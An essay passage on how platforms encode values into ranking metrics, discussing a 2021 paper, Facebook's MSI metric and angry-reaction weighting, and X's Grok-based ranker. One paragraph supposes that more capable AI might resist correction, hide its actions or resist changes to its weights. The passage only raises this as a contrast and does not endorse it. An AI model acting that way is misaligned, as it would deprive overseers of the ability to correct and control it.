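Jonathan Stray, Ivan Vendrov and colleagues took a more practical approach in *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021). They described how companies already build particular values into their ranking by collecting people's judgments, training a model on them and adding the model's predictions to the ranking score. YouTube handles borderline videos this way. Stray and his colleagues thought the method worked, but said companies dealt with one problem at a time and seldom involved users. They called for better measures of whether a recommender serves people's values, and for letting the people affected help design and run it.

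MSI is an awkward case for this programme because Facebook had surveyed users about which interactions they found meaningful, which is more consultation than most metrics get, and the metric still rewarded quarrels. Producers would adapt even to a much better measure, so a company would have to keep checking it against what users think. Immorlica and colleagues offer some encouragement by showing that a platform that ranks by quality does not always lose engagement. They admit that quality is hard to observe, but suggest that occasional feedback from users might be good enough.

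These cases are poor evidence about more capable AI, which might work against correction. A ranking system chooses from a list that other people have supplied. It can't write to a regulator, hide what it is doing or resist a change to its weights. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the ranking stopped counting it. The hard part had been getting managers to agree, so the cases are much better evidence about companies that put off correcting a system they fully control.

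More capable AI might also help platforms avoid some of their old mistakes. Facebook counted words in 2018 because it had no practical way to tell a kind comment from a cruel one, whereas a language model can tell them apart and follow an instruction to favor the kind one. That removes a technical excuse for crude metrics, but companies can still choose to use them. In 2026, X rebuilt its ranking around a model based on Grok, which belongs to a family of language models that can make this distinction, but X uses the model to predict likes, replies and seconds of viewing.
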